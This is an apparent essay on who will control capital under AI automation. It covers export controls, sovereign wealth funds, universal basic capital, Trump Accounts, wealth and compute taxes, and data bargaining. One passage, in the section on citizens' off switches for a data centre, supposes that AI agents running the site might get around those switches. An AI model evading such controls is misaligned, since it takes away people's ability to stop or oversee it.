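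### Permission to sell and permission to connect

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In April 2025 it also blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied hard against the decision. That summer the government agreed to allow sales, but wanted 15 per cent of the revenue. China then discouraged its own companies from buying the chip.

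Nvidia owned the chips throughout and had customers who wanted them, but either of two governments could stop the sale. Nvidia influenced the terms, though, which few smaller companies could have done. Smugglers also still get many of the restricted chips into China despite the controls.

States can also control compute through electricity. In August 2026 Texas paused approvals for data centres that wanted to connect to its grid. Without a connection, a company might own the land, the building and every chip inside and still be unable to compute anything. But a pause on new connections helps the owners of sites that already have power. Those sites become scarcer, so their owners can charge more and may want the pause to last.

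A state's force works best inside its own borders. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, but didn't take the shares. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, where most of its chips were packaged, and European carmakers began to run short of chips. The Dutch government could command the headquarters but not the plant it needed, which was in a country with its own army, and it suspended its order within weeks.

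### When the state needs the owner

Owners who can't resist a government may still be able to move their capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them begins to threaten confiscation. She can't move her buildings, but she can put all her profits into the other country. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, she has twice as much in the safer country as in the other after about eight years. If it earns 40 per cent, this takes about 14 months.

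Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make capital more mobile for this reason, and also because factories without workers can go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or outer space, where no country has jurisdiction. Governments would then have to compete for investment, which would make owners harder to tax as well as to rob. Rapid growth makes this competition more serious, since a country that drives investors away could soon be far smaller and weaker than its neighbours.

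Mobility protects future investment much better than it protects existing capital. A government in a desperate war may not care where investors will build in five years, so it may seize what they have already built. An owner who moves her machines to the middle of the Pacific to escape every government also loses any protection that their police and navies might have given her.

A government may also hold back because it depends on one owner. In June 2025, during a public quarrel, Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the Dragon capsule, which NASA used to take astronauts to the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and judged most of them too vital to NASA and the military to cancel.

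Hegseth could be tougher with Anthropic because, as he told the company, he had many other vendors. Outside options matter here as they do between a developer and its compute supplier, and a state with five competent suppliers can punish one and still rely on the others. If a single company had a model far ahead of the rest, the department would probably have accepted its restrictions or tried to take it over. When a state depends more on a company, the owner has more bargaining power, but the state also has more reason to seize the company.

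An owner could try to command force herself. In the early nineteenth century the East India Company ruled much of India with an army of about 200,000 soldiers. Many of them rebelled in 1857, and the following year the British Parliament transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown. The company didn't use its army to resist, because its directors lived in London under British law and its officers were unlikely to fight their own country for the company's shareholders. A company with machine soldiers would not depend on its officers' willingness to fight.

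The savers behind the $10 billion data centre are protected because there are millions of them and they vote. While elections decide who governs, they may be safer than a billionaire, because a government that robbed them would lose far more support. But unlike a billionaire, they can't threaten to retire a space capsule or build their next factory abroad. If elections stopped mattering, the government would no longer need the savers, though it might still need the billionaire's next chip plant.

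## What would let more people keep control of capital?

The savers at least own something, but about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022 some 42 per cent held no shares, according to Trammell and Patel. If wages became a small part of income, these people would need a claim on somebody else's machines, and the claim would have to hold even after nobody needed their work.

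Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control over capital each would give ordinary people. At the weak end, owners give money away. A universal basic income pays everyone cash. In a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns capital and distributes or spends the dividends. Universal basic capital gives each citizen shares of her own, and the strongest version also gives her a switch to stop the machines.

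| Proposal | Who votes on what firms do | Who receives the income | If the state stops cooperating | If the firm stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The owners | Whoever the owners choose | Gifts can continue | Gifts end |
| Basic income | The owners, within laws that citizens' representatives pass | The state, then citizens | Payments end | The state must force it to pay |
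| Wealth fund | The state, as a shareholder | The state, then citizens or public services | It can keep the dividends | The state can vote against the directors |
| Basic capital | Citizens, if their shares carry votes | Citizens | It must take their shares to stop the income | Citizens can vote or, if the rules allow, sell |
| Basic capital with switches | Citizens | Citizens | Citizens can stop the machines | Citizens can stop the machines |

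Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy. If robot owners valued one another's cooperation, they might keep donations going by refusing to deal with anyone who gave nothing to the public. But a quarrel or a new agreement among the owners could end the donations, and the public would have no say.

A basic income would be safer, at least while citizens elect the government. Critics say it depends on the state's continued goodwill towards people whose work it no longer needs. Trammell and Ho reply that rich people already enforce taxes on one another. If one of them cheats, courts funded by the others' taxes make him pay, and the others keep paying because the same would happen to them. None of this requires the recipients to work, but apart from voting, they would do little to keep the arrangement in place.

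The state might choose shares for people, rather than leave them to buy shares with their cash, because some would save too little or invest badly and because a large fund can make investments that are closed to small savers. Trammell and Ho also argue that a few people who owned nearly all the capital could use it to gain political power, so wide ownership protects everyone. This seems the best reason to do more than hand out cash. Someone who spends her whole payment adds only a tiny amount to the danger of concentrated power, so she has little reason to consider it.

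### Three citizens and one data centre

Imagine the $10 billion data centre is in a country of 5 million people and pays out $1 billion a year in profit. Maya receives an equal share of a 5 per cent tax on the profit. Ingrid's government holds 5 per cent of the data centre's shares through a fund and passes on the dividends equally. Carlos directly owns an equal part of a 5 per cent stake and can vote his shares. Each of them gets $10 a year.

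Now the executives decide to move the chips from medicine to weapons. Maya can vote for a politician who promises to forbid it. Carlos can vote against the directors, but he has only one in every 100 million votes, and his dividend is too small to justify an hour studying the question. Ingrid has no vote in the company, but she may have the most influence of the three because her fund casts 5 per cent of the votes as a block. If the other shareholders split 48 to 47, the fund decides. Trammell and Ho also think that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively could give citizens more say than scattered shares. Such a fund would still lose to a founder with 61 per cent of the votes, like Zuckerberg at Meta.

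If the developer moves abroad, Maya's government may lose the tax. The other two keep their dividends, because a shareholder's claim doesn't depend on where the company is based.

Maya's payment also ends if her parliament votes to stop it. Ingrid's is only slightly safer, as the example of Alaska shows. Alaska's state fund invests oil revenue and pays every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend to save money, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. The fund kept its shares, but each resident lost about $1,000. To stop Carlos's income, a government would have to tax it away or take shares from 5 million people who knew they owned them. That would be politically damaging in a democracy, though perhaps not in a country whose rulers no longer needed voters.

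### Half of every AI company

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a national Public Wealth Fund that would give all citizens a share in AI-driven growth (*20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*). The company calls its proposals "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had suggested a more specific plan, in which each leading American AI developer would put 5 per cent of its shares into a fund like Alaska's, according to cash.ch's *Presse*.

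A bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares to a sovereign wealth fund. His office estimates, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that the fund could start by paying out 5 per cent a year. That would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for every American. If the companies gave up 5 per cent of their stock instead, each person would get about $100.

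The bill offers control as well as income. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions it considered harmful. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders writes that the public would also have equal representation on each company's board. The Congressional Research Service warned that affected companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, according to Prokerala's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

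The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* raises a different concern. If the commission decided by majority, four of its seven members could block the plans of every large AI company in the country. Unlike Anthropic's founders or Zuckerberg, they would have a mandate from elected politicians. But a president who controlled those four would gain influence over the whole industry at once.

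The companies might also come to control the government. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that a fund that profits from Nvidia's growth will support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. It notes that Norway's fund owns large stakes in oil companies and doesn't seem to have made them greener. If a safety rule reduced a company's value by $10 billion, the public would lose $500 million if it held a 5 per cent stake and $5 billion if it held 50 per cent. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the developers offering shares may want insurance against regulation.

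This conflict of interest already exists in part, because the United States taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent. Its government therefore gains more when a profitable company grows than it would from a 5 per cent stake. But the tax applies to all companies, whereas a stake in Intel rewards the government when Intel beats its competitors. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares this to a referee having a personal stake in the teams.

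That portfolio has grown without specific approval from Congress. The largest stake is the 9.9 per cent of Intel that the government bought for $8.9 billion in August 2025. Its value peaked at $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Under the Intel agreement, the government has no board seat and votes with the directors on most matters. The government has also influenced Nvidia, in which it has announced no stake, by deciding which chips the company may sell to China.

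The usual reply to fears of state capture is to separate the fund from the regulator. Ma (2026), in *AI needs its own sovereign fund*, thinks a well-designed fund can do this. Separation would protect the money better than it would protect citizens' say in how companies use their chips. Ministers who can direct the fund can also misuse it, but if no elected official can direct it, Ingrid gets her dividend and has no way to stop the weapons project.

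### Seventy million small accounts

The United States has also enacted a modest form of universal basic capital. A 2025 law created Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. The Treasury began enrolling children automatically on 1 October 2026, and a week later the White House counted nearly 70 million accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Accounts Draw $1B From Families and Friends*. Citizens born from 2025 to 2028 can get $1,000 from the Treasury, but an adult has to apply for it.

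The programme reports more than $9 billion in deposits and commitments, or about $130 per account. At a return of 5 per cent, the Treasury's $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 in 18 years. Families and friends can add up to $5,000 a year, and a child who got the maximum every year would have about $140,000 more. So the accounts give many children their first shares, but also give richer families another way to pass on wealth.

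Trump Accounts give their holders very little control over companies, because most of the money goes into index funds, whose managers vote the shares. Elon Musk has said he will give every American child a share of SpaceX in 2027, according to Business Today's *Trump Accounts hit $1 billion in family and friend contributions*. Because he controls SpaceX's shareholder votes, the gift would spread the company's profits but not control over it.

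Small owners may also sell their capital. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, when inflation was very high. Many people sold them cheaply or put them into funds that failed, and a few investors acquired large parts of Russian industry. Under full automation, someone who sold their only share might never earn enough to buy it back. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that the state may have to limit how fast people can spend their capital. A similar rule already prevents Americans from borrowing against their future Social Security payments.

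This protection also stops Carlos from selling his shares to pay for an operation or to protest against the weapons project. One compromise would let him move his money between companies but not withdraw it, so he could leave a company he disliked without becoming poor.

### A switch for every citizen

The obvious danger of giving citizens off switches is sabotage. If each of 5 million people could shut down the whole data centre, and only one in 100,000 wanted to, that would still be 50 people.

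A safer design would give each person power over only a small part of the site. The data centre has 250,000 chips, one for every 20 citizens. If any 20 citizens could together switch off one chip, those 50 people could stop two of them, which the operators would barely notice. But a million angry citizens could stop a fifth of the site, much as in a strike, and turn it back on when the executives gave in.

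Such switches would be hard to keep working. The citizens would depend on whoever built and maintained them, and AI agents running the site might find a way around them. Moving the work to machines without switches would be even easier, so the scheme would have to cover a large part of all compute. Trammell and Ho think the state might be able to install something like it more cheaply than millions of small shareholders could.

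### Who would pay?

All these proposals except philanthropy require the state to take money or shares from somebody. Rich countries now raise roughly half their tax revenue from personal incomes and social security contributions, which come mostly from wages. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider what could replace those taxes.

As machines displace workers, Korinek and Lockwood expect taxes on consumption to become a main source of revenue. These taxes may later raise too little if AI systems use most of what the economy produces to make more machines. For example, if output is 100, a 25 per cent tax on consumption raises 20 when people consume 80, but only 2.5 when they consume 10. The state would then have to tax the AI systems themselves. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a resource that grows, like a forest. If people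 take a lot now, less will grow for later, so the best tax rate depends on how patient they are.

Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would barely discourage saving, because it taxes spending at the same rate every year. But it would let the ownership of capital keep concentrating. To prevent this, they support Piketty's proposal for a progressive tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes.

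A fairly modest wealth tax would be enough to stop the largest fortunes from growing faster than the rest. If one owner's capital grows by 40 per cent a year and everyone else's by 30, an extra tax of about 7 per cent of her wealth each year makes the growth rates equal. At growth rates of 5 and 4 per cent, about 1 per cent is enough. In both cases, the tax is no more than a quarter of her income from capital. Reversing concentration that has already happened would take a higher rate.

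The main economic objection is that such a tax discourages saving. This would do more damage under full automation than it does today, because growth would come largely from building more machines, and less saving would slow it for as long as the tax lasted. If the tax cut growth from 40 to 36 per cent a year, the economy after 20 years would be 44 per cent smaller than without it. But the economy would still be about 470 times its original size, so most people would probably accept the loss. With growth of 3 or 4 per cent, the trade-off would be much harder.

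A tax on large inheritances might do less harm. People seem to care less about money they leave to heirs than money they will spend themselves, and about half of what they leave is wealth they would have used if they had lived longer. Trammell and Patel would use part of the revenue to add to small inheritances, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby.

But an inheritance tax applies only once a generation. If a family's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 4, a tax of 25 per cent cancels the lead the family gains over 30 years. If the growth rates were 40 and 30 per cent, the tax would have to be 89 per cent. Families could also go much longer without paying it if they used trusts or if people lived to 150. Alternatively, the state could require the very rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth every year.

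### Capital that can leave

A government that wants to tax capital may be unable to, because investors can avoid a higher tax, or the threat of confiscation, by putting all their new investment in another country. Trammell and Patel estimate that an investor who does this, starting with equal amounts in both countries, will have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other after around a decade if the return is 5 per cent, and within a year if it is 100 per cent.

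Fast depreciation makes it even easier to move capital abroad. AI chips lose about 30 per cent of their value a year. An investor who replaces her old chips abroad therefore has twice as much in the low-tax country after about 14 months, even if her total capital doesn't grow.

Countries could respond by coordinating their taxes on capital. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on certain payments from America if they did not report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. Under full automation, however, a tax haven that attracted enough machines might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel have only a tenuous hope that AI could help governments monitor one another and keep their promises.

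Owners can't move land abroad to avoid a tax, and taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. But nobody will own an acre that earns $100 a year if the tax on it is $110, so a tax on land and other natural resources can't raise more than the roughly 5 per cent of world income that they earn.

### Taxing compute and giving it away

Governments could also tax compute directly. Large data centres are hard to hide, and their owners can't easily underreport how many chips they run. The effect would depend on whether chips were scarce. If an owner needs $2 an hour to keep a chip running and customers will pay $3, a tax of 50 cents an hour comes out of the owner's $1 margin and the chip keeps running. Once competition has pushed the price down to $2, the same tax makes owners build less or build elsewhere, and it raises prices for all users, including medical researchers as well as advertisers.

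Dario Amodei suggested a "token tax" to Axios in May 2025, under which perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue from using AI models would go to the government. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would pay about $2 billion a year, or $6 for every American. That wouldn't support anyone yet, but the tax could matter if AI companies received a large part of national income.

The state could provide compute instead of money. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which researchers can use without buying time from a cloud company, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, about 0.3 per cent of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Critics say a public facility will be too small and soon out of date, and that officials will choose the wrong projects. A government could avoid some of the delay of building its own facility by reserving part of every new private data centre, though it would still need a fair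 way to choose who uses it.

OpenAI's list also includes a "Right to AI", meaning affordable access for everyone. Access would help people find work or start a business, but OpenAI would still decide what its models may do. In 2024 Altman described a version that would give people more control, which he called universal basic compute. Everyone would own a share of computing power and could use it, sell it, or donate it to cancer research.

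At the end of 2025, dividing 16 million H100-equivalents among 8 billion people would have given each person a slice of about 17 hours a year on one chip, worth perhaps $35 to $60. But a million people who pooled their slices could have run 2,000 chips all year for a purpose they chose.

### Bargaining over information

People who own no capital may still have information that AI developers want. Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form organisations to negotiate over it. Unlike a wealth fund, these organisations could negotiate how developers use the information as well as what they pay for it.

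Suppose a developer would gain $100 million from the archives of 1,000 local newspapers, and almost as much from 999 of them. A newspaper that refuses to sell loses its fee and hardly affects the developer. If the newspapers sell only as a group and split the gain evenly with the developer, each would get $50,000.

Regulators might treat such a group as an illegal cartel. Vincent and colleagues want competition authorities to declare these groups lawful because the sellers are much weaker than the buyers, though they admit that a cartel of workers could harm markets too. The sellers would also need ways to estimate what their information is worth and to stop developers from copying it without permission.

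Book authors have already won money by acting together. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a class action over pirated copies. But the judge had ruled that training on books the company had bought was fair use, so other authors may get much less unless the law changes.

This kind of bargaining can work long before full automation and doesn't require a new tax, but it gives people leverage only while developers need information they can't get elsewhere. A newspaper can withhold next week's report on the town council, but not the thousands of articles developers have already copied. If an AI agent could attend council meetings and write its own reports, the newspaper would have little left to sell.
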